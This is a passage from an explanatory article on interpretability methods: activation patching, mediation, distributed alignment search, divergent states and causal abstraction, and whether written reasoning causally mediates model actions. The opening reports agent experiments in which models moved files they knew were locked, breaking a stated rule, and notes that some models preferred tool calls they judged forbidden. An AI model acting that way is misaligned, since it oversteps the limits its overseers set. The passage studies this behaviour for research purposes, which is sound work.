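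Giving the model accurate facts also reduced rule-breaking much less than its own reasoning did. In a separate set of 400 prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length gave a rate of 47%. Replacing it with a correct table of every file's lock status and location gave 32%, and the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. This resembles the behavior of the models that judged a tool call to be against the rules but preferred it anyway.

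Swapping the reasoning has a less consistent effect when the agent has to work out the lock's current state. When the lock had switched once, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning and moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had the right reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and 7 with the right reasoning, so the swap made little difference.

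Old reasoning can also mediate an action, though it may be out of date by then. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B wrote a note about a file while it was unlocked, and the file was then locked. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when the old notes were still in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases.

### Editing text and editing hidden states

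Okcu and colleagues compared editing a model's reasoning with editing its activations, using their grid world with a key and a door. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When forced to answer at that point, GPT-OSS-20B gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the added reasoning had originally ended in, and 13% to 17% to the move originally chosen for the prompt.

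The prompt still had some influence. When the borrowed text stopped about 90% of the way through, the model's top choice in 69% of mismatched cases was the move that the text had led to. The figure was 98.5% in control cases where the prompt and the reasoning called for the same move.

Okcu and colleagues found that adding one sentence often changed the model's choice of move. The sentence said that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model gave its original choice a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

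They then edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing those tokens' entire state with the state from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time at the best layer.

These results support the view that text controls the action better than any single hidden state does, but the comparison was uneven. The added sentence explicitly names a move and is available to every later layer. An edit to the last 12 tokens leaves the prompt and earlier reasoning intact. Okcu and colleagues accept that the information they edited may still play a causal role.

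A much finer version of the truncation test stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. By the last quarter of the text, this had risen to 92%. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, and an explicit statement of the choice, where there was one, usually came hundreds of tokens later. So the text as a whole can mediate the move even though its second half has little effect on which move the model picks.

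### Answering from the reasoning alone

All of these models could still read the original input when they acted. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) removes that access. Its model reads a question and writes some reasoning, then has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone, so the question can affect the answer only through the reasoning. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.

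One network does both jobs. Its training reward compares it with a frozen copy of the original model:

reward = ln π(answer given reasoning) − ln π′(answer given reasoning′)

Here π is the probability that the trained network assigns to the correct answer, and π′ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it after reading its own reasoning, reasoning′. The reward is high if the trained network's reasoning makes the correct answer much more predictable than the frozen copy's reasoning did.

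For each question, the network writes several versions of the reasoning. Training converts their rewards into advantages, written Adv, by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then minimises

loss = −Adv × ln u(reasoning given question) − Adv + 0.1 × KL

where u is the probability of writing that reasoning. The first term treats Adv as a constant and makes better-than-average reasoning more likely. The second adjusts the network's prediction of the answer, which is possible because the same weights produce the reward. KL measures how far the network's distribution over reasoning has moved from the original model's, so the last term discourages strange text. The reasoning also has a length limit, which ranges from 50 to 150 tokens on the question-answering tasks.

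For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained an unrestricted version that can see the question when it answers. The accuracies were:

| Task | Before training | Reasoning only | Reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
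| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Closing the direct path therefore lowers accuracy by 3.6 points on average. Most of this drop comes from the exam questions, where accuracy falls by 13.2 points. These questions cover many subjects, and a short text may leave out a detail from the question that matters for the answer.

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or cutting off either end. On the science questions, the restricted model lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the unrestricted one, averaged over types of damage. The difference was 11.2 points for short word problems and about 5 for grade-school maths. In another task, the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens and predicted the next 100. Damage lowered the restricted model's log-probability more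 than the unrestricted model's, by 0.24 when it affected 20% of the text and by 0.98 when it affected all of it.

Much of this difference follows from the design. When all the reasoning is deleted, the restricted model has nothing left to work with, while the unrestricted model still has the article. On the sums, however, the unrestricted model was slightly more sensitive. Replacing 20% of the characters made both models lose roughly half of their correct answers, so even a model that can see the question may depend heavily on its written steps when it can't do the task without them.

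### Where the reasoning comes from

Suppose a restricted lava agent decides to go right because of some red pixels, then writes that there is lava on the left and the right is safer. Its final step reads only this text and turns right. The text is necessary for the turn, and editing it would redirect the agent. But the text wrongly explains why the agent wrote "right", because the red pixels determined that choice before the agent wrote the first word. Removing the arrow from O to A therefore doesn't reveal any more of the computation between O and M.

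Viteri and colleagues claim only that the written reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. They say the model could in principle work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. Text can also carry information that a human reader doesn't notice, much as the concepts in a concept bottleneck model can carry information beyond their labels.

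They give several reasons to think neither happens much in practice. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so on a hard problem it can't reach the answer while reading the question and has to use the written steps. The KL penalty discourages unnatural text, and they argue that ordinary language is also easier to reach through training.

The argument from limited computation is convincing for adding 15 numbers, where accuracy rose from 1% to 98% and the trained model wrote out each partial sum. It is weaker for school science questions. The much larger model that Lanham and colleagues studied answered 88% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly without writing any reasoning, so a model may often compute such an answer before it starts to write. The length limit doesn't help here either, because an answer is shorter than the reasoning and easily fits within the limit.

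Viteri and colleagues' remaining evidence is that one model's reasoning also helps other models. As Llama 3.1 8B trained on grade-school maths, its reasoning became more useful to Llama, Mistral, Phi-3.5 and the much older and smaller GPT-2 for predicting the answers. Reasoning that Mistral wrote about Wikipedia articles likewise helped Llama. They argue that GPT-2 couldn't decode a sophisticated private code, so the useful information must be in ordinary language.

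That is good evidence against a code that only Llama can read. It is much weaker evidence that the steps describe how Llama found the answer, because any of these models could benefit from a text that states the answer at the end. Researchers could test whether the steps are useful by removing the stated answer and checking whether the other models can still work it out from the remaining steps. Even if they can, Llama might have reached the answer another way.

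## From a mediated effect to a claim about reasoning

Whether the mediator is a neuron, a plan or a written text, people usually want to conclude more than that it carries an effect. They want to say, for example, that the lava agent turned right because it represented danger on its left. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Changing M changes the action as predicted.
2. The intervention changed M and nothing else.
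3. M means what its label says.
4. The same route from M to the action operates when nobody intervenes.

If all four premises hold, it is reasonable to conclude that the network chose the action because it represented that content. A patching experiment directly tests only whether changing M changes the action, and it can succeed even if any of the other premises is false. For example, the patched neuron might also store which side the lava is on, it might track redness instead of danger, or the patched value might trigger a reflex that no ordinary view of lava triggers.

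### An effect relative to a comparison

Even the claim that changing M changes the action depends on the reference input. Suppose a researcher compares lava on the left with a pit on the left. The danger signal is high in both views, so patching it from one run into the other changes nothing, even if the agent would never turn without it. If the researcher instead compared lava with clear floor, patching the same signal could have a large effect. Mueller and colleagues add that replacing values with those from another input, with a constant such as zero, or with random noise will identify different components.

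The result also depends on how the researcher measures the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched a single direction in GPT-2 small while it completed sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, but the wrong name ended up with the higher logit in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

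A measured effect is still real, but a claim based on it should specify the comparison and score used. A patch between lava and clear floor can help explain why the agent turned right in front of lava when it would have walked straight ahead on clear floor, but it can't explain why the agent treats lava and pits alike.

### A direction that the network did not use

The 46.7% looks like good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that it does not.

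They found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the effect a hypothesis predicts. Their hypothesis was that the direction records which of the two names, first or second, is repeated. The direction lay in the feedforward block of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to this task. When Makelov and colleagues patched the block's entire activation, which contains the direction, the preference for the right name rose by 8%.

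A part therefore had a large effect when the whole had almost none. A network with three internal numbers shows how this can happen. Let x be 1 with lava and 0 without, and let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

score = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₃ carries the lava's whole effect on the score. The number h₁ changes with the lava but has no influence on the score, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it could influence the score but never changes. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the score.

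We can now patch along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, from the run with lava into the run without it. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs. The patch spreads that difference over both numbers, setting each to 0.5. The score becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as with lava, but the patch changed the score through h₂, which no input ever changes.

In GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the dimensions in the feedforward block are disconnected, because the block turns 3,072 internal numbers into 768 outputs. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of their direction, the effect of the patch fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The disconnected part alone had no effect. They also ran DAS on the residual stream at the same layer, between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that use it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction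 lowered its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they had other evidence that the model uses this direction.

### The dispute over dormant routes

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. The toy network shows part of the difficulty. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between faithful, disconnected and dormant directions is artificial in this network. If we rotate the axes, the mixed direction takes over the role of h₃, and the other two new axes become the disconnected and dormant directions.

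We can also describe h₁ and h₂ by their sum and difference. Patching along the sum raises the score by 1, and patching along the difference lowers it by 1. So perhaps nothing is dormant, and the network has two mediators that always cancel until the patch changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible for real models, because nearly every feedforward block between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. They also point out that to make their direction in GPT-2 small look faithful, a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components, such as the feedforward block and the residual stream.

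The choice between these descriptions matters less than it seems for a claim about why the network acted, because under both, the lava has no effect on the score through h₁ and h₂ together. An explanation that gives the mixed direction as the reason for the turn therefore relies on something that makes no net difference in ordinary runs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a part can outdo the whole without any special mechanism. Let Δ be the change in an internal state between two runs, and let w list how fast the score rises with each number in the state. For small changes,

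effect of patching the whole state = w · Δ

effect of patching along direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where d has length 1 and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the score back.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state changes the score by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and the perpendicular direction contributes −0.207. Patching along the halfway direction also moves the state's second component by 0.354, although the input never changes that component, so this direction doesn't isolate the variable more cleanly despite its larger effect. If w = (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway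 direction still changes the score by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this case.

DAS usually trains its direction with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to find directions of this kind. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on the model's last internal state moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, to aim for the total effect instead of the largest possible effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned effects on the last internal state close to the total effect.

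They recommend comparing any learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. Even an ordinary patch can exceed the total effect, so the total effect isn't always the right standard. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole states at a review's adjective and verb moved the answer by about 120% of the total effect at two layers. The successful direction of Makelov and colleagues scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream, so even that direction's score looks somewhat inflated by this comparison.

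Matching the whole effect also doesn't establish that the patched direction is the one in which the input changed the state. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching along either vector gives exactly 1, but the input changed the state along Δ.

### States that no input produces

The dormant route is one example of a more general worry that patching creates internal states the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

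Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose that a network's natural states for "danger" fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the natural state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so isn't a natural state. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods (adding an average difference between two classes, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS) and found divergence in all of them. They stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate anyone's results.

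Some divergence is harmless. If the rest of the lava agent depends only on whether the danger signal is positive, a patch that sets the signal to 5, a value it never normally takes, has the same effect as one that sets it to 1. Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim, because the same patch could mislead someone studying how a layer in between handles the signal.

In the harmful cases, the patch activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a network adds the outputs of three units and classifies a state as A if the total is positive and as B otherwise. They add the average difference between A and B states to each of two B states, and the network then classifies both as A. For one of them, the positive total comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the classifications would count both patches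 as successes.

A patch can also look harmless in testing but cause problems on inputs that weren't tested. In an extended version of the example, a further input can make the network choose a third class, C. With natural states, the network never chooses C when this input is below 1. After the patch, it chooses C whenever the input is above 0.75. Tests that kept this input low would not reveal the change.

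One check is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and see whether the network still classifies it as A. In the example it does not, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original result depended on divergence. But the check seems too strict, because the second patch also fails it, even though that patch worked through a unit that natural A states use. Both patched states move to the midpoint between the two natural A states, where this network's total is zero.

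Their main remedy is to add a penalty when DAS searches for an alignment. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, is for the distance between a patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended values. If a patch should produce "danger on the left, wall on the right", the target is the average state over real views with both. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on only a modified version of the penalty cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases.

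Grant and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. Reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. The remedy also needs natural examples of the intended combination. If the danger signal always rises when lava is in view, no natural states combine lava with a low signal, so there is nothing to average. The pure direct effect is defined by that combination, so a researcher who insists on using only natural states couldn't measure it in that case.

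It seems better to accept some unnatural combinations and check what happens downstream. If a patched danger signal makes the agent turn, the later components that respond should be the same ones that respond to real lava, and they should respond by similar amounts. Makelov and colleagues ran this kind of check on their suspect direction. After the patch, the feedforward block's output strongly separated the two word orders, but in the opposite direction from before and outside its normal range.

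### Why a complete layer explains nothing

Even if the intervention was clean and the route is the ordinary one, the label could still be wrong, and a large mediated effect does little to support it.

The extreme case is a complete layer. In a plain feedforward network, swapping a whole layer H is the same as swapping the input, so fixing H at its no-lava value gives the no-lava score:

Y(o, H(o*)) = Y(o*, H(o*))

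The pure direct effect is zero, and H mediates 100% of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the same for a transformer if the patch covers every position in the layer and the two inputs have the same length and alignment. The proof makes no assumptions about training or the task, so it also applies to a network with random weights, where nobody would look for a representation of danger.

A complete layer is an uninformative mediator because it may keep everything about the image, including the carpet. An informative mediator has to discard some of that information. For example, a danger signal should have the same value for lava in a bright room and in a dark one, whatever the pattern on the floor.

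A mediator can discard most information and still not be a danger signal, though. The final score for turning right is a single number that discards nearly everything, and it mediates 100% of the lava's effect on a choice that depends only on that score. But if there is lava on the left and a wall on the right, the danger is high and the score for turning right should be low. Before we call M a danger signal, predictions based on that label must be correct in cases like this, where danger is high but the network shouldn't turn right. We must also rule out the possibility that M carries information besides danger, as concepts in leaky concept bottlenecks carry information beyond their labels.

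Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria that cover much of this. A good mediator should use little of the network, apply to a wide range of inputs, explain only the behaviour in question, and stay faithful to the original model. They ask for the fewest causes but require them to be "non-trivial", because otherwise the entire network would count as a single perfect mediator.

### Testing a label with causal abstraction

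Causal abstraction offers a stricter test of the label. Geiger and colleagues treat an explanation as a second, much simpler causal model. The explanation is correct if interventions on its variables have the same results as the matching interventions on the network. Ordinary mediation analysis is the special case in which the simple model is a chain of three variables, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out. A model with more structure than this chain makes predictions that are more likely to fail if the explanation is wrong.

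For the lava agent, the simple model might be

D = 1 if there is lava or a pit on the left, and 0 otherwise

A = turn right if D = 1 and there is no wall on the right; otherwise go straight on

The alignment specifies which part of the network stands for which variable. Here, a value of M above 0.5 stands for D = 1, and a lower value stands for D = 0. An interchange intervention uses a receiving view and a supplying view. In the simple model, we set D to its value in the supplying view, leave the rest of the receiving view unchanged and work out the action. In the network, we patch M in the same way and check whether the action matches the simple model's.

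Consider three possibilities for what M really is. It might be a danger signal. It might detect only lava, while another neuron detects pits. Or it might be a complete layer. The agent's ordinary behaviour is the same in each case. If the receiving view is always a clear floor with no wall, the patched agent does the following:

| Supplying view | M is a danger signal | M detects only lava | M is a complete layer |
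|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, no wall | Turns right | Turns right | Turns right |
| Lava, wall on the right | Turns right | Turns right | Goes straight on |
| Pit, no wall | Turns right | Goes straight on | Turns right |

The usual patch, in the first row, can't distinguish the three. The second row reveals the complete layer, because patching it also transfers information about the wall. This test is especially informative because the agent goes straight on in both original views, so the predicted right turn can't come from copying one run's action into the other. The third row reveals the lava detector, and would also reveal a redness detector if the pit is grey.

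Researchers summarise such tests with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. This score depends on the mix of tests. If 90% of the pairs are of the first kind and 5% are of each of the other two kinds, the lava detector and the complete layer both score 95%. The score also measures only whether the output matches, so it can miss an effect that is much too large.

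### Several explanations that pass the same test

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions so they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

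They tried both of the usual ways to build an explanation. The first was to look for a part of the network that computes XOR by itself, then interpret it. They found many such parts, each with several consistent interpretations. The second was to start from a candidate algorithm and search for it in the network. They tested just two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, and each fitted in several places.

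These explanations are incompatible because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but disagree about which steps the network takes or where it takes them. For example, a network can compute XOR by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, or by checking whether only the first is true and whether only the second is. If both accounts pass every test, the tests can't support the claim that the network used one rather than the other.

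Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatic one is that an explanation may be good enough if it correctly predicts a network's behaviour or lets people control it, even if there are rival explanations. That is reasonable for someone who wants to steer the lava agent away from lava, but not for someone who wants to know why it turned. The other replies are to adopt stricter criteria or to require several kinds of evidence.

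It is uncertain how far the result carries over to large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out rival explanations. A language model's inputs are far more varied, so there are more cases where rival explanations could make different predictions. But the model also has far more parts where an alternative explanation could fit, too many for anyone to list.

### When the alignment does the work

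The alignment between the simple model and the network can be too flexible. M was a single neuron in the lava example, and DAS allows M to be a direction or a group of directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex alignments.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the alignment between them is unrestricted. The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different internal states, and that every possible output results from some internal state.

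These assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every view of the grid leaves a distinct trace in a layer, a sufficiently powerful alignment function can recover the whole view from that layer and compute whether there is danger. When the researcher swaps the danger value, the function can return some internal state that makes the agent turn right. The interchange test then succeeds, but the researcher credits the network with a computation that the alignment function performed.

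Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task. They still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that solves the task by using flexible alignments. They also found that the alignment needed to reach perfect accuracy becomes simpler as a model trains. This suggests that an alignment's complexity is evidence about whether the model implements the algorithm, and that the accuracy score means little unless the complexity is also known.

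Sutter and colleagues agree that allowing only linear alignments, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions, avoids the trivial result. But they point out that this restriction also rules out any variable that a network encodes non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

The restriction matters more if non-linear causal variables are common. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small recurrent networks that repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations, but no non-linear causal variable was known in a pretrained large language model. The restriction therefore seems a sensible working assumption, although researchers who mostly search for linear variables are likely to miss non-linear ones.

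A linear alignment can still mislead, since the suspect directions in GPT-2 small and in the toy network with h₁, h₂ and h₃ are both linear.

Another reply is to test the alignment on kinds of input that were not used to find it. If a flexible function has merely learned the right outputs for lava and pits, there is no particular reason to expect it to work for broken ice. In their artificial task, Grant and colleagues found an alignment using one cluster of classes and tested it on another cluster that depended on the same two variables. Alignments trained to keep patched states natural transferred better than those trained only to produce the right outputs, and greater divergence in training was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes.

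It would also help to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search finds "danger" there with similar accuracy, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced a danger signal.

### The evidence each claim needs

"The network represents danger and acts on it" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one of them may say nothing about the next. For the lava agent, with a clear floor as the reference:

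| Claim about M | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Information about danger is present | A probe predicts danger from M on new inputs, better than a similar probe does on a suitable control | Whether M affects anything |
| The network uses M | Giving M a value from another ordinary run changes the score, random changes of the same size do not, and the effect is consistent with patching the whole component that contains M | How much of the lava's influence passes through M |
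| M is sufficient for the turn | Patching M's lava value into the clear view makes the agent turn right, through the components that respond to real lava | Whether the agent would also turn without M |
| M is necessary for the turn | Patching M's clear-floor value into the lava view stops the turn | If the agent still turns, whether M normally matters and a backup has replaced it |
| "Danger signal" correctly describes M | A simple model with a restricted alignment predicts the results of patches on new kinds of input, including cases where danger comes apart from redness, from lava and from the action itself | Rival descriptions that make the same predictions in every case tested |
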